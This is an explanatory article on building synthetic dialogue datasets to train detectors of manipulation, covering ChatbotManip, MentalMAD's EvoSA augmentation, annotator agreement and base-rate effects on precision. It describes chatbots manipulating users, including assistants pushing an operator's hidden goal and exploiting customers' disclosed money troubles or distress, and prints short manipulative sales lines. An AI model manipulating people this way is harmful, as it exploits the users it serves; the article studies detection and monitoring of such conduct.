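# Synthetic manipulative dialogues for training detectors: how language models write them, how realistic they are, and how they could be misused

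## What manipulation detectors do and why their training data is scarce

A manipulation detector is a program, usually a language model, that assesses whether one speaker in a conversation is manipulating another. Some detectors also name the tactic, such as guilt-tripping or gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement). In Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?*, the computer scientist Yuxin Wang describes a hoped-for tool that would warn victims early that the other party is trying to manipulate them. Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, instead envision using detectors to monitor chatbots that might steer customers towards whatever suits the company running them.

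To train a detector, researchers need conversations that people have labelled as manipulative or harmless. Few exist, so several groups have used language models to produce synthetic dialogues, which are conversations written wholly or partly by a model. Whether these dialogues can help a detector recognise manipulation between people depends on how researchers make them and how they define manipulation.

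### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including by giving honest reasons. Manipulation influences people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, usually for the influencer's benefit. This is a working definition, because philosophers have not agreed on one that covers every tactic people ordinarily call manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, 2018, revised March 2026) lists ten such tactics, including nagging, guilt trips, peer pressure and exaggerating the advantages of one option.

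*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996), an early attempt to define manipulation, compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal. On this account, deception is the kind of manipulation that works on belief. Other kinds don't require lying. In one of Noggle's cases, a couple have agreed to take turns choosing the restaurant, and the one whose turn it isn't sulks until the other gives in.

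Unlike manipulation, coercion leaves the victim's judgement intact but removes every acceptable alternative, as when a robber points a gun. Some philosophers place both on one scale of pressure, with rational persuasion at the bottom, manipulation in the middle and coercion at the top, which makes the boundary between manipulation and coercion a matter of degree. Toxic language is wording that is rude, disrespectful or hateful. It overlaps with manipulation in cases like intimidation, but a manipulator can be polite, and friends can swear at each other without trying to influence anyone.

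The sharpest disagreement is about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that the target must be unaware of the influence and unable to easily become aware of it. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, grants that this clearly distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which happens in the open, but rejects it because a guilt trip can be obvious and still manipulative. A defender of the hidden-influence view can answer that someone who sees the guilt trip and gives in anyway has merely acted on a bad reason. Klenk instead proposes that manipulation is careless influence, where the manipulator disregards whether the method gives the target any real reason to comply.

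In practice, dataset builders have mostly followed Klenk in not requiring manipulation to be hidden. The seven tactics in *ChatbotManip* include guilt-tripping and peer pressure, which can both be done openly. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) treats hiddenness as a matter of degree and does not require every feature in its taxonomy to be present.

The most important definition for detectors comes from *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of film dialogues that many later projects reuse. It defines mental manipulation as the use of language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception "for the manipulator's benefit". Taken literally, this wrongly excludes a friend who manipulates someone into staying away from an abusive partner, which Noggle counts as manipulation, and wrongly includes a salesman who earns a commission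 by describing a product accurately. The paper's list of techniques is also too broad, since one of them, "persuasion or seduction", includes logical reasoning when a speaker uses it to lower someone's defences.

Detectors also lack information that definitions of manipulation depend on. Noggle's 1996 account depends on what the manipulator regards as a faulty belief or an unsuitable emotion, while other philosophers ask what is actually faulty. A detector has access only to the words, so it can observe neither, however the definition is worded.

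### Open and subtle versions of one request

Suppose a shop assistant wants to sell a warranty on a washing machine. The table gives three ways of going about it.

| Version | First line | Second line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informative | "The warranty costs $60 and covers repairs in years three to five." | "Most machines don't break down in that time, so it's mainly for people who'd hate a surprise bill." |
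| Openly manipulative | "I've spent an hour helping you, and now you won't even take the warranty?" | "I had you down as someone who looks after their family." |
| Subtly manipulative | "You've clearly done your homework, so I won't bore you with the small print." | "Most careful buyers just add the cover and stop worrying." |

The openly manipulative version uses guilt and then a dig at the customer's self-image, and the customer can probably see both. In the subtle version, neither line is rude, and both could be true. The compliment steers the customer away from the small print, and the remark about careful buyers makes refusing feel careless. A reasonable person might still call this ordinary sales talk. Whether it is manipulative depends largely on facts that a transcript may lack, such as what the small print contains.

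Subtlety, in this sense, is the degree to which manipulation is visible only over the whole conversation and not in any single line. Researchers can ask a language model for it directly. For *IMPACTeen*, a collection of texts about social influence on teenagers, Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write each text with the technique either "subtle and discreet" or "obvious and explicit".

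### From labelled dialogues to a classifier

A detector takes a transcript as input, often with the speakers' names replaced by "Person1" and "Person2" so that the model cannot learn from the names. It usually outputs a single yes or no for whether the conversation is manipulative. A detector that identifies specific tactics outputs a yes or no for each one, because a conversation can contain several.

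Before training, several people label each dialogue. The researchers then reduce those labels to one, either by majority vote or by keeping only the dialogues on which everyone agreed. They split the labelled dialogues at random, typically using 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings (the validation set) and 20% for a final test on dialogues the model has not seen.

During training, the model outputs a probability for each label, and a loss function takes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. After each batch of examples, an optimiser adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the average loss. This process reinforces the use of any feature that predicts the label, including shortcuts, which are features unrelated to manipulation.

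Researchers can also skip training and ask a general-purpose model whether a dialogue is manipulative, with or without a few worked examples in the prompt.

### Measuring a detector

Wang and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-13B, both long since surpassed by newer models. Annotators had labeled 399 of the 583 test dialogues as manipulative and 184 as harmless. The counts below are for prompts without examples.

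| | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-2-13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulative dialogues flagged | 272 of 399 | 398 of 399 |
| Harmless dialogues flagged | 73 of 184 | 176 of 184 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| F1, manipulative class | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Macro F1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Precision is the share of flagged dialogues that are manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 272 + 73 = 345 dialogues, so its precision was 272/345, or 0.79. Recall is the share of manipulative dialogues that the detector flagged, here 272/399, or 0.68. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low.

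Llama-2-13B flagged nearly every dialogue as manipulative, so it isn't a useful detector, even though its F1 on the manipulative class is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's (0.82 versus 0.73). Macro F1 reveals the problem because it averages the F1 scores for the manipulative and harmless classes. Llama-2-13B scores only 0.08 on harmless dialogues, which brings its macro F1 down to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.53 on them. Wang and colleagues also noticed that OpenAI's models tended to raise false alarms by mistaking general toxicity, such as profanity, for manipulation.

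Even these numbers overstate how well a detector would perform in use, because more than two thirds of the test dialogues were manipulative. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations that are manipulative. Suppose the base rate is 1 percent, and GPT-4 Turbo screens 100,000 conversations with the same error rates as before. It would flag about 680 of the 1,000 manipulative conversations and about 39,300 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so precision would fall from 79 percent to under 2 percent. Contro and colleagues likewise do not consider the detectors they tested ready for monitoring large volumes of conversation.

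All of these measures treat the human labels as correct, so it matters how much the annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading because two people guessing at random will often match. Kappa, which equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), corrects for this. If two annotators each call 50 of 100 dialogues manipulative and give the same answer on 80, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.596, conventionally considered moderate agreement, with three annotators per dialogue.

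Kappa can be low even when annotators mostly agree, if one label dominates. Suppose each annotator calls 90 of the 100 dialogues manipulative and they again match on 80. Chance agreement is now 0.82, and kappa drops to about −0.11. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.76 for the same answers. In *ChatbotManip*, about 80 percent of the conversations came from prompts asking for manipulation. Its agreement on manipulation in general is 0.80 by AC1 but only 0.61 by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. Agreement figures from different datasets are hard to compare unless they use the same measure.

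### Why real examples are scarce

Much manipulation happens in private, between partners, relatives or colleagues. *DialogPII* (2026), a synthetic dataset for finding personal information in transcripts, lists ethical approval, informed consent and extensive data protection as requirements for sharing real dialogues. Consent is probably especially hard to get here, since a manipulator has little reason to give it. The human conversations researchers do have are therefore public or performed. Shen and colleagues list film scripts, courtroom transcripts and 220 dialogues from reality television.

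Manipulative dialogues are also rare. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, sampled 102,000 dialogues from transcripts of web videos. They used known manipulative phrases and a language model to pick out likely cases, then added some random dialogues, for a total of 9,401 candidates. Three people labelled each candidate, which makes about 28,000 readings, and 5,000 dialogues passed quality control. Searching for known phrases favours manipulation that uses them and probably misses much of the subtler kind.

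Reading manipulative dialogues is unpleasant. Wang and colleagues softened profanity in the film dialogues to spare their annotators, who still reported fatigue and, after long sessions, began to see manipulation everywhere. This strain harms the quality of the labels as well as the annotators. Gao and colleagues warned their annotators about distressing content, let them withdraw at any time and offered psychological support.

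Gao and colleagues point out that individual lines often look harmless, and the intent emerges only from the dialogue as a whole. *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on violence against women and girls, goes further and models abuse as escalating over a relationship. Yet the dialogues in Gao's collection average fewer than four turns, and those in *MentalManip* six or seven. Dialogues this short can hardly capture manipulation that develops slowly, which is where detectors are most needed.

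Synthetic dialogues avoid many of these problems. Researchers can generate as many as they like, at any length, and add a matched benign dialogue for each manipulative one, using the same model and procedure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also describes simulated conversations in which the model under test could behave more adversarially than would have been acceptable with human participants. But synthetic dialogues could also help someone train a manipulative chatbot, a risk that Wang and colleagues already raised about their film dialogues.

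The prompt for a synthetic dialogue specifies what it should contain, which gives the dialogue an intended label without human annotation. The perceived label, which human readers would give the finished text, can differ, and Gao and colleagues note that synthetic data often diverges from human judgement. Making the text realistic also takes work. People rewrote 563 of the roughly 1,030 texts in *IMPACTeen* to make them sound like teenagers' conversations.

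### Three ways to make them

The simplest method is to ask one model to write a whole conversation from a prompt. Contro and colleagues fill a template with a tactic, a scenario, the options open to the user and the option the chatbot should push. Szczęsny and colleagues specify more, including the relationship between the speakers and whether the target gives in, and generate three texts for each of 330 combinations. This gives close control at little cost. But the same model writes both sides, so the prompt it uses to write the target's replies may already specify how the conversation should end.

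Another method has a model write variants of seed dialogues, which are existing labeled conversations. Gao and colleagues give a model two seeds with the same label and ask for a new dialogue that combines and alters them. A hundred seeds with one label yield 4,950 possible pairs, so a small collection can grow quickly. Variants keep some link to the original speech, but they are unlikely to cover kinds of manipulation that the seeds lack. There is also a risk of label drift, where a variant no longer fits the label it inherited.

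The remaining method is to let two models converse, one as the influencer and one as the target, each with its own instructions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* gave the simulated target a level of expertise and a level of resistance. The target can then push back in unplanned ways, but researchers have to work out afterwards what happened, which is difficult. In *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026), a set of 3,201 simulated text-message scams, the automatic labels for how each conversation turned out initially had a mismatch rate of 49.8 percent. *ConVAWG* allows more control by planning the sequence of events first and then having models with assigned personalities act it out.

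## ChatbotManip: asking a model to write a conversation around a named tactic

ChatbotManip, which a group at King's College London released in June 2025, is a dataset of conversations in which one model wrote both sides. Contro and colleagues wanted to detect manipulation by chatbots, so every dialogue is between a chatbot and a simulated user. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, all well behind today's models, wrote the dialogues. Seven people then rated them, both for manipulation in general and for each tactic. The prompt for each dialogue is known, so anyone can compare the prompt's instructions with what the raters saw.

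### What goes into a prompt

Each manipulative prompt contains the scenario, the options, the option to push, the tactic with a one-sentence definition, and some fixed instructions. The instructions are to write a realistic conversation of at least ten turns and to end with a line that reports the user's choice and rates, out of ten, how well the conversation represents the tactic. Anyone training a detector on these transcripts has to remove that line first, because it can give away the label.

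In the paper's worked example, a chatbot helps a family with young children through airport security. The four options are all things to sell: a paid fast lane, a bundle of bags and toiletries, a lounge membership and paid help with the luggage. The model could still write a family that resists the sales pitch as most people do, by buying nothing, but the prompt doesn't suggest it.

The scenarios fall into four categories: consumer advice, personal advice, advice to citizens, and arguments over controversial propositions. For example, a navigation app offers a paid routing service, a voter asks about a referendum on nuclear power, or a chatbot argues that social media platforms should verify every user's identity. The categories overlap. In one sample filed under personal advice, a meeting assistant is selling its own premium version.

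ChatbotManip uses seven of the ten manipulation tactics in Noggle's encyclopedia article. Contro and colleagues picked this list because ordinary people understand its terms and they suit the oversight of chatbots.

| Tactic | What the manipulator does |
| --- | --- |
| Guilt-tripping | Makes the target feel guilty about not complying |
| Peer pressure | Suggests that refusing will lower the target in the eyes of friends or peers |
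| Negging | Makes the target feel inadequate, with compliance as the way to disprove it |
| Reciprocity pressure | Does a small favour first, so that the target feels obliged |
| Gaslighting | Makes the target doubt their own judgement and lean on the manipulator's |
| Emotional blackmail | Threatens a personal cost for refusing, such as sulking or ending a friendship |
| Fear enhancement | Dwells on a feared result of refusing and intensifies the fear |

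Some of these tactics fit a chatbot awkwardly. A navigation app has no friendship to withdraw, so a model asked for emotional blackmail has to improvise. Others are defined broadly. The definition of fear enhancement, unlike Noggle's 1996 account, doesn't require the fear to be unsuited to the situation, so a forceful but accurate warning could meet it. An adviser who correctly tells a user that they have misread a contract comes close to meeting the definition of gaslighting.

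Two kinds of control prompt name no tactics. One asks the chatbot to persuade the user without saying how, and the other asks it only to be helpful. In the published sample of a helpful conversation, the chatbot discusses safety, energy prices and Germany's experience of closing its reactors, and the user is still undecided at the end. In the three published samples where the chatbot tries to persuade the user, the user agrees or is starting to agree by the end. Four samples are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds across the dataset, a detector could score well by checking whether the user is persuaded. Adding harmless dialogues in which the user also comes to agree would remove that shortcut.

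### When the prompt and the readers disagree

Readers saw manipulation in about 84 percent of the dialogues whose prompts named a tactic. The share was nearly as high, about 75 percent, when the prompt asked only for persuasion, but about 10 percent when it asked for help.

The number of dialogues behind these percentages is not entirely clear because the paper gives two figures for the share of explicitly manipulative prompts. The share is about 80 percent in the text but 60 percent (450 of 746) in the table of counts. The 80 percent figure may include persuasion prompts, since manipulation and persuasion prompts together would make up that share if the other 296 prompts were split evenly between persuasion and help. The estimates below use the counts and assume that even split.

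| The prompt asked for | Prompts | Readers saw manipulation | Estimated manipulative dialogues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A named tactic | 450 | 84% | 378 |
| Persuasion only | 148 | 75% | 111 |
| Help | 148 | 10% | 15 |
| All | 746 | about 67% | about 500 |

Suppose a researcher trains a detector on the intended labels instead of the human ratings, and treats persuasion prompts as harmless because they never mention manipulation. The harmless class then holds 296 dialogues. Readers would call about 126 of them (43 percent) manipulative, and training would penalise the detector for flagging them. Leaving out the persuasion dialogues helps a good deal, but about 87 of the remaining 598 labels (15 percent) would still conflict with readers' judgments.

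The perceived label may still be wrong. The 16 percent of dialogues that were prompted to include a tactic but didn't look manipulative to readers are probably a mixture. In some, the model may have written something too mild to count as manipulation. In others, the manipulation may have been so subtle that readers missed it, and philosophers who think manipulation has to be hidden would consider those the best examples in the dataset. Ratings can't distinguish the two cases. A detector trained on ratings learns to find the manipulation that people notice, which is a reasonable goal for handling complaints but a poor one for warning people about manipulation they miss.

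The persuasion dialogues have a different problem. In the published sample, the navigation app promises exclusive routes and savings of up to $50 a month on fuel. If those claims are true, this is a fairly ordinary sales pitch. But the service doesn't exist, so readers can't check the claims and have to judge the dialogue by its tone.

Intended labels also leave out some tactics. Contro and colleagues found that when the prompt asked only for persuasion, readers most often saw gaslighting and fear enhancement in the dialogues from each of the three models. These tactics presumably also appear when a model is told to use guilt-tripping. If only the requested tactic is marked as present, the detector learns that the others are absent from dialogues where people can see them. The broad definitions may partly explain this result too, since a chatbot that argues against a user's first opinion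 already gives them a reason to doubt their judgement.

### How far seven raters agreed

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). The alpha of 0.61 for manipulation in general means that raters disagreed 39 percent as much as they would have if their ratings had been shuffled. For negging, alpha is 0.17, so they disagreed 83 percent as much. At that level, whether a dialogue is labeled as negging depends more on who rated it than on its content. The paper also lists gaslighting and guilt-tripping among the tactics with low agreement, so readers struggle to consistently identify the tactic that models supposedly fall back on most.

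Contro and colleagues averaged the raters' scores for each label on a seven-point scale and counted an average of four or more as a yes. They describe this as the average rater agreeing that the tactic was present, but four is the midpoint of the scale, so a dialogue that left its raters undecided counts as manipulative. A stricter cut-off would shrink the manipulative class, perhaps most among the persuasion dialogues, where doubt is probably greatest.

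The paper's conclusion refers to manipulation as the general population perceives it, but six of the seven raters were between 25 and 34, and all seven had degrees.

### What the detectors got right

Contro and colleagues compared small models trained on the rated dialogues with large models that they only prompted. They divided the dialogues into five parts (folds), each with the same mix of requested tactics and generating models. They trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. Each detector gave eight answers per dialogue, one for manipulation in general and one for each tactic.

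The best small model combines two older components, BERT (a language model from 2018) and a BiLSTM network. The dialogues average over 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than BERT can read at once, so BERT encodes each sentence separately and the BiLSTM reads the encoded sentences in order, forwards and backwards. This model's F1, averaged over the labels, was 0.61. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.62 with no training on the data, and adding five rated conversations to its prompt did not change its score.

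Because of that near-tie, the paper's 2025 abstract called small trained models comparable to large ones, but only one small model supports the claim. The other two, Longformer and DeBERTa, scored 0.52 and 0.48, below every large model in the comparison. They also had the joint highest accuracy, at 0.78, against 0.75 for Gemini and 0.68 for BERT+BiLSTM. Accuracy here is the share of individual yes-or-no answers that match the ratings. Most tactics are probably absent from most dialogues, so a detector can do well by usually answering no. The claim is gone from a revised abstract on Civic and Responsible AI's *AI oversight* page, written for the paper's version at a July 2026 workshop at ACL, a large language-processing conference. The new abstract says that large prompted models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro detect manipulation best and that small ones need more work.

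| Label | Gemini precision / recall | Gemini F1 | BERT+BiLSTM precision / recall | BERT+BiLSTM F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer pressure | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Gaslighting | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.51 |
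| Fear enhancement | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Negging | 0.44 / 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Manipulation in general | 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.81 |

BERT+BiLSTM has the higher F1 on five of the seven tactics, but it tended to report either no tactics or nearly all of them, so it was mostly just judging whether a dialogue was manipulative. A detector like that scores well on tactics that appear in most manipulative dialogues and badly on the rest. It missed almost four in five cases of reciprocity pressure, and its F1 of 0.75 for gaslighting may reflect little more than how often the raters saw gaslighting.

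Gemini's pattern of answers across tactics was closer to the raters'. Its typical mistake was to flag a tactic that the raters didn't see. It caught 91 percent of the dialogues in which raters saw fear enhancement, but raised slightly more than one false alarm for every correct flag. The results for negging were similar, but the raters agreed so little about that tactic (alpha of 0.17) that it's hard to say how many of the false alarms were Gemini's errors.

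Even on the single judgement it was making, BERT+BiLSTM did less well than its F1 of 0.81 suggests. If 67 percent of the dialogues are manipulative, a program that flags every dialogue has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80, which is only 0.01 lower. Gemini's F1 of 0.91 is 0.11 above that baseline.

### The same detector at a base rate of 1 percent

Gemini's precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.96 imply a false-positive rate of about 29 percent, because about 67 percent of the test dialogues were manipulative. Out of 1,000 such dialogues, 670 would be manipulative, and Gemini would flag about 643 of those. At a precision of 0.87, it would flag about 739 dialogues in total, so it would wrongly flag about 96 of the 330 harmless ones.

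If Gemini screened 100,000 conversations, 1 percent of them manipulative as in the GPT-4 Turbo example, it would catch 960 of the 1,000 manipulative ones and wrongly flag about 28,700 others, so only about 3 percent of its flags would be correct.

This calculation assumes that 67 percent of the rated dialogues are manipulative, that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same outside the test, and that the raters were right. The first assumption matters least. At the 1 percent base rate, about 4 percent of flags would be correct if 60 percent of the rated dialogues were manipulative, and about 2 percent would be correct if 76 percent were. The 80 percent in the paper's text would imply roughly that higher share.

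The second assumption is weaker and probably makes the result too pessimistic. By the estimates above, readers judged about 242 dialogues harmless, and around 109 of these came from prompts that asked for manipulation or persuasion. All of Gemini's false alarms could have come from this group, and an ordinary request, such as one for a soup recipe, would be much less likely to trigger one. But for half the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 percent, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 29 percent to just under 1 percent.

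Similarly, when Wang and colleagues were building their film dataset, they had GPT-4 search an entire corpus of film dialogue without first filtering it for likely cases. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged, and only 464 (34 percent) were manipulative. Film scripts are full of conflict, so the share would probably have been even lower for ordinary conversation.

### Recommendations nobody asked for

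Intended labels work better when they describe something visible in the text. Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, used the same general method to generate 630 conversations about products, in three classes of 210. In the solicited class, the user asks for a recommendation. In the unsolicited class, the assistant brings up a product unprompted, and in the third class nobody sells anything. These labels show who raised the product first. They don't show whether the assistant was manipulative, because a suggestion can be open and accurate or misleading whether or not the user asked for it.

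The group built the dataset in two phases. For the first 300 conversations, they varied the user's age, from children aged three to ten up to the elderly, and the product, with half the products real and half invented. The other 330 added one of eleven influence tactics from a 2020 study of salespeople by Nathaniel Hartmann and colleagues, including ingratiation and pressure but also rational persuasion. The unsolicited prompts called for covert trickery in the first phase but only subtle guidance in the second, so the "unsolicited" label covers two different requests.

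For the harmless conversations, the model wrote ordinary small talk in the first phase. In the second, it removed the selling from existing conversations but kept their length and flow, which gives the detector a much closer comparison.

Two annotators read all 630 conversations and corrected or regenerated any that didn't fit their label. Most fit the first time, though ten were borderline because the assistant introduced the product subtly. The conversations matched their labels far better than those in ChatbotManip, probably because it is easy to see whether the user or the assistant mentioned the product first.

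| Detector | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4, no examples | 65.4% |
| GPT-4, told the small detector's answer | 68.7% |
| GPT-4, three worked examples | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told the small detector's answer | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.9% |
| SBERT+BiLSTM, the small detector | 78.6% |

The small detector works like the one in ChatbotManip but uses a different sentence encoder. It takes up about 400 megabytes, so it could run on a phone, and people could check private conversations without sending them to a company. Giving Llama the small detector's answer raised Llama's accuracy to almost exactly the detector's, which suggests that Llama mostly copied the answer.

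One worked example per class raised GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing solicited from unsolicited by 21 points, while examples made no difference in ChatbotManip. The solicited/unsolicited distinction is a convention that a model can learn from one or two examples, but models don't seem to learn the difference between manipulation and persuasion that way.

All of these scores call for caution. The sales prompts told the generating model to put special quotation marks around the first mention of the product, and a worked example that Deol and colleagues gave GPT-4 still contains them. If the test conversations also kept the marks, a detector could distinguish selling from small talk by punctuation alone, although it would still have to work out who had asked.

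### Newer models and harder comparisons

Detecting manipulation by prompting is still hard, even with newer models. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) wanted an interface that warns people when a chatbot uses one of 17 tactics on them. Two of the researchers labelled 100 chatbot replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49. A language-model classifier's agreement with their labels was close to chance, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11.

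The researchers returned to labels based on the intended tactic, but applied them to each reply rather than to a whole conversation. Before each reply, the manipulative chatbot had to choose at most one tactic, and the interface displayed that choice. None of the 12 people in a preliminary study rejected a label outright, but they came from the researchers' own networks, and being told that a reply contains emotional pressure may make it easier to find some. The approach also needs access to the chatbot's plan, which an outsider doesn't have.

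Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, worked from the outsider's position on a much larger scale. They studied shop and service assistants whose operator, the business running them, has given them a goal the customer can't see. For each of 540 scenarios, they recorded which of two options a model recommended when it had no such goal, then made the other option its goal. In one version the customer mentions something personal, such as being short of money, and in a matched version the customer says the opposite. Fifteen models wrote 619,600 replies.

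Labelling these replies by their instructions would have produced many wrong labels. With an open instruction to sell, the nine open-source models pushed the goal in 54 percent of replies, and they pushed the same option in 14 percent even with no instruction. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed it, at 2.1 percent or less under every instruction. Labels based on instructions become less accurate as models get better at declining, and a researcher who labelled GPT-6.1-sol's dialogues as manipulative because the prompt asked for manipulation would have a manipulative class with almost no manipulation in it.

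Jiang and colleagues had two language models judge each reply, so the labels depend on those models' judgments. Where the two models gave the same verdict and two human annotators agreed with each other, the models' verdict matched the humans' 96 percent of the time.

In their hardest test, the detector sees only replies that push the goal and must identify which ones exploit what the customer disclosed. The harmless replies are ordinary salesmanship, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a sales pitch. Half the replies are exploitative, so guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted but not trained for the task, both averaged about 62 percent. Both are smaller, cheaper models, and larger ones might do better. A DeBERTa trained on 5,252 replies scored 79 percent from the reply alone and 83 percent when it also read the customer's message.

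The amount of training data probably matters a great deal. DeBERTa was the weakest detector in ChatbotManip, which offers at most about 600 dialogues to train on at a time. When Jiang and colleagues cut their training set to 824 replies, the chance that a detector ranked a random exploitative reply above a random ordinary one fell from about 89 percent to between 60 and 66 percent.

They also kept replies unchanged and swapped the customer's disclosure for its opposite. In 4,226 cases this flipped the judges' verdict, since the same sentence about spreading the cost, for example, can be harmless to one customer and exploit another. A detector given only the reply could do no better than chance on these cases, while one given both sides of the conversation got 96 percent right.

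Detectors trained on a fixed list can do worse on cases outside it. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, customers disclose one of four things: distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. The models' most common tactic was different for each. For people short of money, for example, they recast the price as a saving. When the researchers left one of the four disclosures out of training and tested on it, the detector scored 73 percent on the same ranking measure, compared with 84 percent for a detector trained on equally many replies covering all four. ChatbotManip's test never leaves a tactic out of training, so its scores don't measure how well a detector would handle a tactic outside its list of seven.

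## MentalMAD: making new examples from a small labelled collection

In ChatbotManip, a model invents each conversation from a named tactic. With augmentation, a model instead writes variants of labelled seed dialogues. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Detecting Mental Manipulation via Annotation-Free Data Augmentation* (Gao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) described one such method, MentalMAC, which the group later renamed MentalMAD. Many of its seed dialogues come from MentalManip, the film collection, so faults in those dialogues or their labels can carry over into the variants.

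### Where the film dialogues came from

Wang and colleagues started with the Cornell Movie Dialogs Corpus, which holds 220,579 exchanges from 617 film scripts. Manipulation is too rare in the corpus to find by having people read everything, so they first collected 175 phrases common in manipulative talk and searched for sentences containing all or most of the words in one of them. This gave 1,406 dialogues. They also had GPT-4 Turbo flag dialogues throughout the corpus. They checked 1,378 of the flagged dialogues and found that about two thirds were flagged wrongly, so they trained a BERT classifier on the checked dialogues and used it to pick the 3,739 most likely cases from everything GPT-4 Turbo had flagged. After they removed duplicates and fragments, 4,876 dialogues remained.

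Seventeen students, 14 of them women, labelled these dialogues, with three students per dialogue. Each student said whether the dialogue contained manipulation and, if so, chose up to three of 11 techniques. If they saw a victim, they could also choose up to two of five vulnerabilities, such as naivety or dependency. About 4,000 dialogues passed a quality review. One version of the dataset includes all of them, with the majority label. A stricter version includes only the 2,915 on which all three students agreed, 2,016 manipulative and 899 harmless.

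In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo called 312 of those 899 harmless dialogues (35 percent) manipulative. The figure probably overstated the problem even then. Most of the candidates for labelling were dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo had already flagged once, so the harmless ones are largely its own earlier mistakes. For the same reason, they are closer to a collection of quarrels, threats and flirtations than to a sample of ordinary harmless conversation.

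Wang and colleagues also tried training detectors on seven existing datasets about toxic language and mental health. Of these, a set of posts about stress worked best for Llama-2-13B, giving 72.7 percent accuracy on the test dialogues from the strict version of MentalManip. Training on MentalManip itself gave 76.8 percent, and calling every dialogue manipulative would have scored about 69 percent. Related data is evidently a weak substitute for manipulative dialogues, but the strict version has only about 1,750 dialogues to train on.

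### How EvoSA writes a new dialogue

EvoSA is the part of MentalMAD that makes more training dialogues. The name combines evolutionary operations, in which parents produce altered offspring, with speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking, such as promising, accusing or asking a favour. A program draws two dialogues with the same label at random from the training set. These are the parents, and a single prompt takes a language model through seven steps to produce their child:

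1. Selection: the model picks lines from both parents that perform different speech acts.
2. Recombination: it joins those lines into one dialogue.
3. Alteration: it changes features such as the tone, wording, roles, theme and setting.
4. Polishing: it makes the result coherent and natural.
5. Analysis: the prompt states the parents' label, and the model works out why they carry it.
6. Label check: the model uses that analysis to make sure that the child deserves the same label.
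7. Revision: it rewrites the child where necessary and keeps its length between those of the parents.

Gao and colleagues write the rule for choosing parents as

(x′, y′) = T((xᵢ, yᵢ), (xⱼ, yⱼ), p), with i ≠ j and yᵢ = yⱼ.

Here x is a dialogue, y its label (manipulative or harmless), T the generating model and p the prompt. The two parents must be different dialogues with the same label, which is also the child's label y′. The roughly 1,200 manipulative dialogues in MentalManip's strict training set could form more than 700,000 pairs, but the group generated only 1,700 manipulative children from the film dialogues. They also generated enough harmless ones to keep the original proportions, which works out to about 760.

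The rule applies only to the yes-or-no label. One parent may rely on flattery and the other on threats, and the child may use neither. So EvoSA, unlike ChatbotManip's prompts, can't supply examples of a particular technique on request.

The label check is also weaker than it sounds, because it is only an instruction to the model that writes the child dialogue, and no separate test rejects a child that fails. The prompt tells the model to output only the finished dialogue, so a model that doesn't reason before answering never writes the analysis down. Llama 3 70B, the generator in the study's first version, is such a model.

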